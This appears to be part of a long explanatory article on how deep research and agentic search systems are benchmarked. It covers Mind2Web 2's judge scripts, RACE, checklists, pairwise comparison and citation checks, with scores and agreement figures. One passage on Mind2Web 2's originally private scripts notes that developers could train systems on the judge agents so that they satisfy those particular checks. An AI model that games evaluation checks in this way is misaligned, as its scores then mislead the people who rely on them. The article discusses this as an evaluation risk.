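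A published script from the benchmark's development set shows how much these settings affect the score. The task is to find the commit (a recorded change to a code repository) that added the LLaVA model to Hugging Face's transformers library, and to give its ID, date and authors, with links to their GitHub profiles. This task does have a stored answer, which lists five authors. The root is sequential, with the commit before the authors, and the date is a critical part of the commit branch. Under the published rules, an answer with the right commit and authors but the wrong date therefore scores 0, because the failed commit branch blocks credit for the authors.

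Within each author's branch, the name checks are critical and the profile link is the only non-critical check. A comment in the code describes the link as "nice to have but not essential". But critical checks earn no points when a non-critical one is present, so an author with the right name and no link scores 0, the same as an invented author. The script also compares each name with the stored list separately and never tests whether the five names differ, so an answer that repeated one real author five times could pass that part. Each check is sensible on its own, and the problems arise only from how they combine.

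### How the researchers wrote the scripts

The trees have 50 nodes on average, and the largest has 603. Writing so many detailed scripts by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers built a toolkit of reusable parts and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draft each script. They gave it the task, the design principles, the toolkit's functions and examples of common mistakes.

The script then went through two kinds of automatic repair. In one, a program ran the script on an answer from OpenAI Deep Research, with every verification set to return "true", and sent any error messages back to the model until the script ran without crashing. This catches programming errors but does not test whether the checks are right. In the other, the model reviewed its own script several times against a checklist, looking for missing requirements and faulty logic.

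Human annotators then reviewed the scripts in two stages. First they read each script and corrected its tree, which usually needed fixing when it mixed sequential and independent checks in complicated ways. Then they ran the script on one real answer from each of six randomly chosen systems and examined the verdicts. They often had to change the extraction and verification instructions so that the script would accept reasonable variations. To avoid fitting the scripts to those particular answers, they corrected only critical errors and omissions.

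The tasks needed similar care. People proposed tasks from their own search needs, experts revised them, and at least two more people completed each task before it entered the benchmark. The researchers estimate the total at more than 1,000 hours of human work, or nearly eight hours per task. Each new task requires this work again, but it is easier to justify than writing a reference answer that goes out of date after a month, because a rubric tree can stay valid through many changes in the right answers.

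### Results from mid-2025

The researchers collected answers from ten systems between April and June 2025, with three runs per task. They reported scores on the 120 test tasks and kept the other ten as public examples. Seven people worked on 30 of the test tasks, with three people on each. The table's last column gives the share of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts fully succeeded.

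| System | Partial score | Success rate | Success in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (30 tasks) | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Grok DeepSearch | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Claude Research | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
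| Perplexity Pro Search | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Hugging Face Open Deep Research | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| OpenAI Operator | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| ChatGPT Search | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The two main measures rank the systems in roughly the same order. The order differs for some close pairs, such as Perplexity Deep Research and Grok DeepSearch, but most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

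The published version of *Mind2Web 2* concludes that the best system reached 50 to 70 percent of human performance in about half the time. In its table, the system's success rate is 52 percent of the human rate, and its partial score is 68 percent of the human score. These ratios are rough because the systems were tested on 120 tasks and people on 30. The human score is also not an upper limit, since people could stop after an hour and their most common error was overlooking a condition of the task. One person listed a dataset from the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as the work of an American university.

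To see whether systems struggle with changing information, the researchers separated out 57 tasks that involve relative dates or changing facts such as prices. Most systems scored lower on these tasks than on the rest, but Operator and people did about equally well or better. The researchers attribute this to live browsing, since Operator and people use websites directly and can see, for example, which rooms are free. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups of tasks may differ in other ways. Operator's overall score was also among the lowest, so live access wasn't enough for a high score.

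Some of Operator's failures were in its citations. In one task, it reached the correct page but reported a link that differed from the real address by a few words. The researchers make source checks critical wherever a user could reasonably expect a link, so a true statement with a broken link earns nothing. People examined one answer per task from each of five systems on the 30 tasks. They found an invalid link or an unsupported claim in 23 percent of OpenAI Deep Research's answers and in at least half of the answers from each of the other systems. A low score can therefore mean that a system found the wrong information or failed to document the right information, and only the scores of individual leaves show which.

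These results are now mainly of historical interest. By mid-2026, several newer models had scored between 84 and 87 percent on BrowseComp, according to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* tracker. The *Mind2Web 2* project has a leaderboard for the 120 test tasks, and the team offers to pay for judging submitted answers.

The researchers originally kept *Mind2Web 2*'s test scripts private because a developer could use the judge agents as a source of training rewards, which would teach a system to satisfy these particular checks. In October 2025, the team released all the scripts and rewrote several tasks with relative date ranges to make the benchmark easier to use. Anyone can now run the whole evaluation, but readers of a new high score on the leaderboard should ask whether the developer trained on the scripts.

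### Where the 99 percent figure comes from

The researchers report that their judge agents are correct 99 percent of the time. They tested this on two answers to each of 15 randomly chosen tasks, using only answers that annotators had not used to refine the scripts. They left out answers that had failed completely, because these would have been easy to judge.

One evaluator, who knew the tasks but had not worked on the scripts, first reviewed the 15 trees and agreed with all of them, but suggested slightly stricter scoring in two. The evaluator then judged every leaf by hand without seeing the judge agent's verdicts. The evaluator and the judge agent disagreed in 35 of the 720 pairs of verdicts. An experienced developer of the judge agents examined these 35 cases and discussed them with the evaluator.

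| Cause of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The human evaluator made a mistake | 27 |
| The page hid the relevant text in a collapsed section | 4 |
| The model was too strict or too lenient | 3 |
| Two cited pages gave different years, 2016 and 2017 | 1 |

The researchers count the seven cases in the middle rows as errors by the judge agent, which gives it an accuracy of 99.03 percent (713 of 720). Four of the seven errors happened because the fixed script could not open parts of a page, and a judge that could click would probably avoid them.

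The study re-examined only the disagreements, so it would have missed any false claim that both the evaluator and the judge agent accepted. The evaluator was wrong on 27 of the 720 checks and the judge agent on 7, so if their errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be about 0.3. But their errors are probably not independent, because both applied the same rubric and the same page can mislead a person and a model alike, for example by showing last year's price in large type and this year's in a footnote. The true accuracy could therefore be lower than 99 percent, but the data are not enough to estimate by how much.

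The person who settled the disagreements was also a developer of the system under test. The result may still be fair, since counting doors or comparing prices leaves little room for opinion, and the evaluator took part in the discussion. An outside arbiter who also rechecked a random sample of the agreements would have made the figure more credible.

The two sides agreed on 685 of 720 checks, or 95.1 percent, before anyone reviewed the disagreements, and this is the better figure to compare with other studies. *WebRetriever* (2026) finds that earlier automatic judges generally agree with people less than 88 percent of the time on 300 web tasks. Those judges gave one verdict on an agent's entire run, which is harder than checking a single requirement, such as whether a wardrobe is white. Much of Mind2Web 2's advantage may therefore come from its tree, which is meant to break the evaluation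 into easier questions. Accuracy per check also differs from accuracy per answer, because a typical answer in the study had 24 checks and one wrong verdict on a critical check can change the answer's score.

The test also does little to detect faults in the trees. The evaluator judged each leaf by the rubric as written, so a script that omitted a requirement for five different authors could get every leaf right and still give the wrong score. The study's only safeguard against this is the evaluator's review of the trees, which relies on one person's reading of 15 of the 130 tasks.

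### Tasks that the design excludes

The judge agents are reliable partly because the researchers chose tasks that suit them. The researchers told task writers to avoid several common types of request, illustrated here with constructed examples.

| Type of request | Example | Why a tree of page checks fails |
|---|---|---|
| Values that change very quickly | How many dollars is a euro worth right now? | The page may show another value by the time anyone saves it |
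| "Cheapest", "list all" or "top ten" | Find the cheapest hotel in Lisbon. | A page can confirm a price but not that nothing cheaper exists |
| Subjective or vague wording | Find a nice hotel in Lisbon. | Two careful evaluators can disagree |
| Claims that need several pages at once | Find a hotel whose photos show the same room on two booking sites. | Each check looks at one page |

Task writers may make an exception for "cheapest" or "list all" if the answer is fixed or can be checked on a fixed page, such as an official list of prize winners. Claims from several pages are also acceptable if each can be checked separately and simple logic can combine the results, as with the prices on a shopping list.

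The researchers also avoid tasks that require a login, a video, a website in a language other than English, complex calculation, or text that appears only after a click. The Lisbon request is a borderline case. The researchers welcome questions about room availability on a given date, but many booking pages show a price only after the user enters dates, and a small hotel may have a site only in Portuguese.

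These limits matter when somebody reads the score as a measure of everyday usefulness. People often want a recommendation and ask for it with words like "good" and "best". The benchmark has to replace "a nice hotel" with conditions such as a minimum rating and a maximum distance from the centre. The resulting task is realistic for a traveller who has already decided what "nice" means, but a system gets no credit for helping people decide.

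Changing information causes problems even within these limits. *AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models perform as judge agents, borrows tasks from Mind2Web 2 but omits shopping and travel because links, prices and ratings change too quickly for the evaluation to be reproduced. A tree for the Lisbon request will still be valid next year, but the pages needed to check an old answer against it will be gone unless somebody saved them.

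The judge agent checks whether the cited page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a claim passes even if the page is wrong. The researchers assume that cited pages are truthful, and the benchmark doesn't assess the credibility of sources. This assumption is safe for a piece of furniture on IKEA's own site. But on a medical or political question, a system can find a page to support almost any claim, and the tree would give credit to an answer that accurately cites a bad source.

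## Scoring whole reports with criteria, reference reports and comparisons

Suppose a hotel company asks an agentic search system whether to open a budget hotel in Lisbon. A judge can check facts in the report, such as last year's visitor numbers or competing hotels' prices, against web pages. But the company also wants the system to weigh these facts, state what is uncertain and recommend a decision, and two good reports may recommend opposite decisions. Mind2Web 2 avoids such requests because careful evaluators can disagree about them. Benchmarks that include them mostly use one of four methods, or a mixture.

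| Method | What the judge receives | What the judge returns | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | One report and a list of yes-or-no questions | A yes or no for each question | A wrong figure can pass, and minor items count as much as vital ones |
| Weighted criteria with penalties | One report and criteria with positive or negative weights | A verdict on each criterion | A good total can hide a serious omission |
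| Scoring beside a reference report | The report, a stored report and a list of criteria | Two scores for each criterion | The result depends on the stored report, which ages |
| Side-by-side comparison | Two reports on the same request | A preference or a tie | The winner may still be a bad report |

### Checklists

A checklist divides a request into small yes-or-no questions for a judge to answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), calls such criteria atomic because the judge decides whether a report does something, not how well.

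One request in LiveResearchBench concerns the size and growth of the American market for enterprise AI services in 2024 and 2025. Its checklist has nine items, such as whether the report gives the market size for both years and whether it focuses on the United States. The judge marks each item 0 or 1, and the score is the average of these marks.

The items do not contain the market size, so the checklist stays valid when analysts revise their estimates, but a report with an invented figure also passes the item. If the checklist included the correct figure, a grader could detect the invention, but the checklist would go out of date with the next revision. Every list of criteria for a time-varying answer involves this choice between including the facts and only asking whether the report provides them.

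LiveResearchBench's 100 tasks took more than 1,500 hours of human work. Wang and colleagues asked people in companies, universities and everyday life what they would want from a deep research system, and domain experts drafted requests based on the answers. OpenAI's and Google's deep research systems then proposed clarifying questions, which the experts used to settle the scope of each request and, where it mattered, the audience and format. Some requests contain a placeholder that the benchmark replaces with the date of evaluation.

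GPT-5 drafted the checklists. Experts labelled each item as appropriate, inappropriate, valid but unnecessary, or in need of change. Other experts reviewed those labels, and a final group resolved the conflicts.

### Weighted criteria with penalties

The company in the Lisbon example would probably forgive a report that skipped the history of local tourism, but not one that gave no recommendation. A plain checklist treats the two omissions alike. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assigns a weight from −5 to 5 to each of its 2,593 criteria for 101 requests. Criteria weighted −5, −4, 4 or 5 are mandatory, and the others are optional. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, such as a false statement or a digression, and a report "meets" it by committing the fault.

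If *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 when the report meets it and 0 otherwise, the score for one request is

score = (sum of all *w*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ) / (sum of the positive *w*ᵢ).

Here is a constructed rubric for the Lisbon request, applied to two reports.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends for or against opening, with reasons | 5 | met | not met |
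| Compares the prices of competing hotels | 4 | met | met |
| Estimates how demand varies over the year | 3 | met | met |
| Explains the permits that a new hotel needs | 2 | not met | met |
| Presents a forecast as an established fact | −4 | met | not met |

The positive weights add up to 14. Report A scores (5 + 4 + 3 − 4) / 14 = 0.57, and it would have scored 0.86 without the fault. Report B scores (4 + 3 + 2) / 14 = 0.64, which beats report A even though report B never answers the company's question. Sharma and colleagues define mandatory criteria as minimum requirements for a valid response, but the formula only gives them larger weights. In a tree like Mind2Web 2's, a failed critical criterion would set the score to 0.

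Because the denominator leaves out the penalties, a report with enough faults can score below zero. A report also loses the same four points for one overconfident forecast as for ten, unless the rubric lists each forecast separately.

In 2025, the best systems met less than 68 percent of the weighted criteria. Sharma and colleagues attribute the lost points mainly to missed implicit context and weak reasoning about what the systems had found. In line with this, Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives ChatGPT's deep research system an overall score of 74.2, with 83.6 on requirements the user stated and 70.4 on unstated requirements that a knowledgeable reader would expect.

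Scores on the same benchmark are not directly comparable when they come from different grading schemes. Sharma and colleagues test both a yes-or-no verdict and a three-way verdict that gives partial credit. Meituan used the yes-or-no verdict for its results, whereas StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) gives its system's score as 61.42 under the three-way scheme.

### Scoring beside a reference report

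Judges that see one report at a time tend to give nearly every report a high score. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, found this in early experiments, so they show the judge a second report for comparison. Their benchmark has 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, from people with doctorates or senior practitioners with more than five years' experience. Their scoring method, RACE, has five steps:

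1. The judge reads the task and decides how much weight to give four fixed dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and the program averages the weights.
2. For each dimension, the judge writes criteria for this particular task, with weights that add up to 1.
3. The judge reads the new report and a stored reference report together, and scores both on every criterion.
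4. The program computes a weighted total for each report, first within the dimensions and then across them.
5. The final score is *T* / (*T* + *R*), where *T* is the total of the new report and *R* that of the reference.

For the Lisbon request, the judge might give depth a weight of 0.4 and readability only 0.1, and write a criterion about how the report handles uncertain forecasts. If the new report's total is 7 and the reference's is 8, the score is 7 / (7 + 8) = 0.47, which benchmarks usually report as 47. A score of 50 means the judge rated the two reports equally.

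The scores look closer together than the reports are. OpenAI's system scored 46.98 in 2025, which corresponds to a total about 11 percent below the reference's. Grok's Deeper Search, at 40.24, was about 33 percent below. (Dividing the score by 100 minus the score gives the ratio *T* / *R*, although this is only approximate for an average over many tasks.)

Sharma and colleagues object that the method is circular because one model writes the criteria and another wrote the reference. A judge may favour the topics that models tend to cover, and no person has decided that those topics matter. Wang and colleagues, who built LiveResearchBench, add that many of the 100 requests omit the audience, format or scope, so systems can reasonably interpret them differently. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) responds to such weaknesses by refining the prompts and adding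 fixed checklists.

### When the reference report ages

Du and colleagues chose their references from reports that Google's Gemini Deep Research wrote in April 2025. In their own test, Gemini scored 48.88, about what one would expect when a system's reports are scored against its own earlier ones. In September 2026 the benchmark still used these references, according to Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, although GPT-5.5 had replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

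An old reference report affects scores on time-varying requests first. A Lisbon report from April 2025 would contain that spring's prices. In RACE the judge is given the task, the two reports and the criteria, but no sources, so it must use its own knowledge to decide which of two conflicting prices is current. Every later system gains points merely for running later if the judge recognizes the newer prices as better, and may get no credit for a correct update if it doesn't.

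Scores also crowd together as systems improve. If the judge scores out of 10 and the reference earns 8, even a perfect report gets only 100 × 10 / (10 + 8) = 55.6. The top eight systems on the September 2026 leaderboard scored between 53.1 and 56.0. Meituan's system led ChatGPT's by 0.30 points, with 55.25 against 54.95. The four commercial products from the original test scored 0.8 to 1.1 points higher on this leaderboard than in 2025, and their order was unchanged. The new judge is the most likely reason for this increase, which is about three times Meituan's lead.

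Newer references would spread the scores out again but would also change their meaning. If a new set of references earned totals 20 percent higher, a system at 55.25 would drop to about 50.7 even though its reports hadn't changed. The benchmark's maintainers could rescore the old reports, but for time-varying requests they would be comparing last year's answers with this year's reference.

### Side-by-side comparison

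A judge can also compare two systems' reports directly and decide which is better. Wang and colleagues do this to score depth of analysis in LiveResearchBench. The judge compares each system's report with one from Open Deep Research, an open-source system running on GPT-5, and gives both reports 1 to 5 points on each of five aspects, such as the quality of causal reasoning and the discussion of trade-offs. It then scores them again in the opposite order, because position can influence the verdict, and the scores from the two rounds are averaged. A report wins if its total is more than one point higher; otherwise, it's a tie.

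The published win rate leaves out ties, which can mislead. A system with 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties has a win rate of 60 percent, the same as one with 60 wins, 40 losses and no ties. Only Gemini Deep Research and Deerflow+, the researchers' improved version of an open-source system, won more often than they lost against the baseline, Open Deep Research. Wang and colleagues conclude that most systems collect information well but analyse it poorly. The results show this only relative to the baseline, and a weaker one would have made all the other systems look better.

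Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepResearch RewardBench* that models that compared reports ranked them more accurately than models that scored each one separately. The models received groups of two, three or four reports of similar length on one task, without the benchmark's criteria. Ranking became much harder with more reports. GPT-4.1 picked the better of two reports 91.9 percent of the time, but put four in the correct order only 33.3 percent of the time. The best model ordered four correctly 60.6 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for random guessing. The correct order came from criteria-based scores checked by people who had doctorates or were working towards them. The study therefore measures how well a comparison reproduces a rubric's ranking, and is weaker evidence of which method is closer to readers' judgments.

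Comparison is also expensive. Nine systems form 36 pairs for each request, and a benchmark that swaps the order needs 72 judgments.

### Choosing a method for each quality

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a grade from 0 to 10, with a description of what each grade means. Wang and colleagues tried this for LiveResearchBench with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and the grades agreed with people's less than 60 percent of the time on every quality. The judges' explanations showed that once a judge had formed a favourable impression, it rarely went through the report sentence by sentence, so it missed errors and gave inflated grades.

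The researchers therefore chose a separate method for each quality and averaged the verdicts of the two judge models.

| Quality | Method in LiveResearchBench | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Checklist of ten common faults, the same for every task | 98.3% |
| Coverage | Checklist written for the task | 100% (on a looser measure) |
| Consistency | The judge lists contradictions, and each one lowers the score from 100 | 82% |
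| Links for factual claims | The judge lists missing or misplaced links, with the same deductions | 85.9% |
| Depth of analysis | Side-by-side comparison with the baseline | 92.5% |

A sixth measure checks whether the cited pages support the claims. The 100 percent figure for coverage seems to mean that people always agreed with at least one of the two judge models, which is a weaker test than agreeing with the models' average.

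These choices make sense because whether a report mentions seasonal demand is a yes-or-no question, while depth has no natural unit and is easier to recognize next to another example. Counting contradictions suits consistency because it forces the judge to read closely, but it favours short reports, which have less room for contradictions, as Wang and colleagues note about Perplexity's concise answers. The presentation checklist has a similar problem, since one spelling mistake fails the same item whether the report has 300 words or 10,000.

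Separate scores also show trade-offs that an average would hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search had the best consistency score of the 17 systems (76.5) and the worst presentation score (51.9). Grok-4 Heavy covered the most checklist items (89.3 percent) but was unremarkable in depth.

### Where the criteria come from

Every method except a bare comparison needs a list of things to look for, and what counts as a good report depends on where that list comes from.

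People write all the requests and criteria in ResearchRubrics. One person drafts a request and its 20 to 43 criteria, a second revises them with the first, and a third makes a final review. This took over 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per request, compared with about 15 in LiveResearchBench. Sharma and colleagues think the extra work is worthwhile because reviewers who start from a model's draft tend to stay close to it and overlook what it left out. Their "experts" have a strong background in science or engineering and are good at designing tasks, but they don't necessarily specialize in the subject of the request.

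*DeepResearch Bench II*, as Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes it, extracts criteria from articles published by experts. Its 132 tasks have 9,430 criteria, about 71 per task, and people spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. A report meets a criterion only if it contains the required fact or inference, and numbers must match explicitly. Because a system could copy from the original article, a report gets −1 for any criterion that it supports by citing that article. The criteria contain specific facts, so they catch wrong figures, but they are also fixed at the article's date and reflect what its author chose to include.

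The same four systems get very different numbers from the three benchmarks.

| System (September 2026) | DeepResearch Bench (beside a reference) | DeepResearch Bench II (facts from articles) | ResearchRubrics (weighted criteria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |
| ChatGPT | 54.95 | 47.16 | 74.21 |
| Claude | 53.43 | 48.18 | 72.91 |
| Gemini | 50.21 | 46.72 | 64.92 |

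Meituan, which built LongCat, ran the comparison. Not every system has a score for every task. The same systems rank first and last in all three columns, but ChatGPT and Claude swap places on DeepResearch Bench II. The gap between first and last is 5 points when reports are scored beside a reference and 15 when they are scored with weighted criteria, so a three-point lead means more in the first column than in the third.

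**Pooled facts.** In some of the public TREC retrieval evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, assessors list the facts, or "nuggets", that a good answer should contain and label each one vital or okay. If the Lisbon request had eight vital nuggets and a report contained six of them, its recall would be 6/8 = 0.75. Missing an okay nugget would not lower its recall. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that some versions give a nugget more weight when more assessors agree on its importance, and that others use language models to extract the nuggets and find them in the answers. A pool of facts from several systems' answers is broader than one expert's knowledge, but a later system can still find a vital fact that is not in the pool. LiveDRBench has the same problem with its lists of claims.

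RubricAtlas bases its rubric on what professionals routinely analyse in each type of report. It sorts 3,079 Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and uses models to find the questions that recur within each type. One example is which capabilities give a firm an advantage over its peers, and whether that advantage can last. The rubric divides each question into required results, and each result into yes-or-no checks. It contains no company names or figures, so it can be reused to score reports on other firms.

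A report gets no credit for a required result if it makes a substitution that the rubric lists as a fault. Suppose the question about advantages has three required results with three checks each. A report names the firm's capabilities and explains what could erode them, passing all six checks. For the comparison with peers, it passes two of three checks but uses an industry average instead of named competitors. The rubric lists that as a fault, so the whole result scores 0. The question then scores (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, whereas the share of checks passed would be 8/9 = 0.89. Questions that most reports of a type address have a weight of 10, and less common ones, which the researchers consider deeper, have a weight of 20.

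RubricAtlas also measures how much a single source leaves out. For the median type, an individual expert report covers only 54 percent of the type's questions. When the researchers scored ten systems only on the questions in each task's source report, the average score rose by 10.5 points and about 9 of the 45 pairs of systems swapped places (Kendall's tau of 0.60 with the full ranking). Replacing the judge model swapped only about three pairs. The experiment narrowed an existing rubric and did not build new ones from single reports, so it doesn't directly test DeepResearch Bench II. Still, it suggests that the choice of source article can matter more than the choice of judge.

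The rubric measures whether an analysis is present, not whether it is correct. The method also needs a field where professionals publish many similar reports, as stock analysts do. It would be hard to find thirty published analyses of whether to open a budget hotel in Lisbon.

**Agreement among models.** Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, removed people from the process almost entirely. They gathered ten systems' reports on each of 104 real financial requests and had models write 14,450 candidate criteria from those reports. Two filters then reduced the list:

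- Three judge models had to agree on a criterion for all ten reports. This left 3,687 criteria.
- At least one report had to pass the criterion and at least one had to fail it. This left 2,600, an average of 25 per request.

To check the model judges, three financial analysts with about ten years' experience assessed a sample of 4,052 criterion-report pairs. The analysts' majority verdict matched the models' in 90.4 percent of the pairs. When the analysts were unanimous and the models were too, they agreed 98.67 percent of the time.

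Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold", meaning that they are reproducible and useful for telling systems apart. A gold criterion may still be unimportant or even wrong. The filters also discard information about how good the reports are. They removed 1,056 criteria that every report passed and 31 that every report failed, although users and developers would want to know about a requirement that every system misses. The second filter did not change the ranking of systems, but it widened the gap between the best and worst from 25.6 to 36.4 points.

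*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds criteria from links between Wikipedia articles. A model starts from one article, selects linked articles up to three steps away and arranges them in a tree. Each task uses ten main branches of a tree, and each link becomes a criterion for whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked topics. The 144 tasks have 44,102 criteria, about 306 per task. The system being tested receives only a general request.

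DRBench Pro scores breadth and depth separately, because a count of the criteria met would not distinguish a report that touches every branch lightly from one that follows two branches to the end. The breadth score weights all ten branches equally. The depth score gives the most weight to the best-developed branches, and it gives less credit for a distant link if the report skips the links leading to it. The combined score is the geometric mean, √(breadth × depth). A report with a breadth of 0.16 and a depth of 0.64 gets 0.32, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.40.

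Three experts rated 72 reports without using this formula. Their overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the combined score and 0.60 with a plain count, so the arrangement of the criteria mattered about as much as their content. Claude Opus 5 had the highest combined score, 57 percent.

A Claude model had also built the trees. When the researchers had another company's model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten tasks, Claude Opus 5 fell from 56.8 to 40.2 percent and Grok 4.5 from 51.3 to 37.6. Claude still led, but its lead relative to the spread of scores was less than half as large. Some of its original lead may therefore come from choosing links in a similar way to the Claude model that built the trees, although ten tasks are too few to be sure.

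### Good reports that the list did not foresee

All these lists give a report points only for content that their writers anticipated. If one system discovers that Lisbon is about to limit new hotels in the centre and recommends buying an existing one, its report gains nothing for this unless a criterion mentions it, even though it may be the most useful advice the company receives. A competitor that covers the expected topics one by one scores higher. Training systems on such lists would push them towards thorough, predictable reports.

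A judge that compares reports directly can notice unexpected strengths. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines direct comparison with fixed criteria, using 40 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, its successor and ResearchRubrics, with reports from nine systems. The 776 criteria for scoring reports separately cover whether each report does what the user asked and most questions of evidence. Another 323 guidelines are for comparing two reports, mainly on reasoning, synthesis and readability. The judge works from passages in both reports and can have a second model look up a claim that matters to the verdict.

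In one example, two reports answer a request about Japan's elderly consumers up to 2050. One estimates total demand and tests how sensitive the estimate is to income, and the other divides older people into groups with different needs. Both can meet every criterion, but a reader still has to decide which one helps more.

People compared 80 pairs of reports without knowing which system wrote them, and the researchers tested which automatic method matched their preferences.

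| Method | Agreement with people (80 pairs) |
|---|---|
| Criteria and comparison together | 86.25% |
| The judge compares the full reports, without criteria | 83.75% |
| Comparison only, with CompareDR's guidelines | 82.50% |
| The judge writes new criteria for each pair (OpenRS) | 78.75% |
| Separate scoring only, with CompareDR's criteria | 77.50% |
| The original benchmarks' own scoring | 63.75% |

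The low figure in the last row casts doubt on the leaderboards of those three benchmarks, though with 80 pairs the margin is wide (52.5 to 73.75 percent). The elaborate method at the top of the table matched human judgments on only two more pairs than a plain comparison did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from showing the judge both reports. Ties remain a problem for all the methods, and the combined method recognized none of the seven pairs that people considered equal.

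In a second experiment, the researchers edited one report for each task to make it better, worse or different but equally good, and people confirmed the direction of each change. The combined method recognized 32 of the 40 improvements, while separate scoring recognized 6, even though its list covered the same qualities. Gaps in the list therefore explain only part of the problem. A judge that sees one report at a time also tends to give the improved version the same marks as the original. Both methods were weak at noticing damage, with the combined method catching 19 of 40 cases and separate scoring 14. The researchers also tuned the threshold for a tie on the same examples, which probably inflates all the results.

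Meituan, whose LongCat system came second in CompareDR's ranking, took part in the study. The evaluation used at least 688 million tokens (units of text, somewhat shorter than words). In a trial, comparing a new system with two existing ones per task instead of all six cut the added cost by about 64 percent and changed the total score by about 0.3 points on average.

StepFun trained Step-DeepResearch with a checklist-style judge and used expert comparisons of reports as a check. It built ADR-Bench, a set of Chinese tasks from commercial research, policy analysis and software engineering, because it considered existing benchmarks too far from what users need. The experts' comparisons were converted into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the time. Step-DeepResearch was close to the leading commercial systems in these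 ratings and on ResearchRubrics. That is mildly reassuring, since a system that had merely learned to satisfy checklists should have done worse with human readers, but StepFun designed both the test and the system.

Maintainers can also revise the list. When a report makes a good point that nobody foresaw, they can add it as a criterion so that all later reports can earn credit for it. Some training methods do this continuously. Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes one, DR Tulu, whose rubrics change with the model and the evidence it finds. But revising a benchmark's criteria, like replacing its questions, makes scores from different dates hard to compare. In the constructed Lisbon rubric, a report that met the criteria with weights 5, 4 and 3 and had no faults scored 12/14 = 0.86. If the maintainers add a criterion of weight 5 about the limit on new hotels, and the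 report doesn't meet it, its score falls to 12/19 = 0.63.

CompareDR avoids this by fixing its criteria before any evaluation, and accepts that they may miss something. A benchmark that revises them instead needs to keep every old report, rescore it under each new list and publish the list's version with each score. Even then, a report that recommended a site in the centre before the city announced its limit will lose points for missing information that was not yet public.

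## Checking a report's claims against sources

Since an invented figure can satisfy a checklist, an evaluator also has to check a report's individual statements. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the report into claims, each of which is either true or false.
2. Pair each claim with the links that the report gives for it.
3. Fetch the linked pages.
4. Have a judge decide whether each page supports its claim.
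5. Turn the verdicts into shares and counts.

Unlike Mind2Web 2's scripts, this procedure covers everything a report asserts, and it needs no criteria written for the task.

### From atomic facts to cited sentences

Splitting a text into claims comes from tools that did not check links. FActScore (2023) divided generated biographies into short "atomic" facts and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE (2024) also splits text this way, but it runs Google searches for each fact and judges it from the snippets in the results. Evaluators of research reports now mostly check each claim against the page cited for it, or use agents that read whole documents before judging.

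Splitting sentences into claims can also remove context. From "In August, budget hotels charged 6 percent more", a tool may extract "Hotels charged 6 percent more", which may be false for the year as a whole. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges whole sentences and gives the verifier the full report as context. A sentence fails if any part of it fails.

FACT, the citation check that Du and colleagues built into DeepResearch Bench, uses a model to extract each statement together with its web address. If several statements take the same fact from the same page, the model keeps only one. A program then fetches the page's text, and the model judges whether the text supports the statement.

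Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, use a conventional program to find the links. A link at the end of a passage counts for all preceding sentences that have no link of their own. Suppose three sentences cover Lisbon's visitors, prices and permits, and the only link, at the end, leads to a page about permits. The rule creates three sentence-source pairs, and two fail. A more lenient rule would count one good citation and two uncited claims.

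### Links that work and claims that fail

Onweller and colleagues ran three checks on reports from 14 models, using 130 requests from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. The first tests whether the link opens. The second has a judge read up to 5,000 characters of the page and decide whether it covers the claim's topic. The third tests whether the page supports the claim's specific facts, and a claim fails if the page contradicts it, omits it or leaves it uncertain.

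| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right subject therefore learns little about whether the figures are there.

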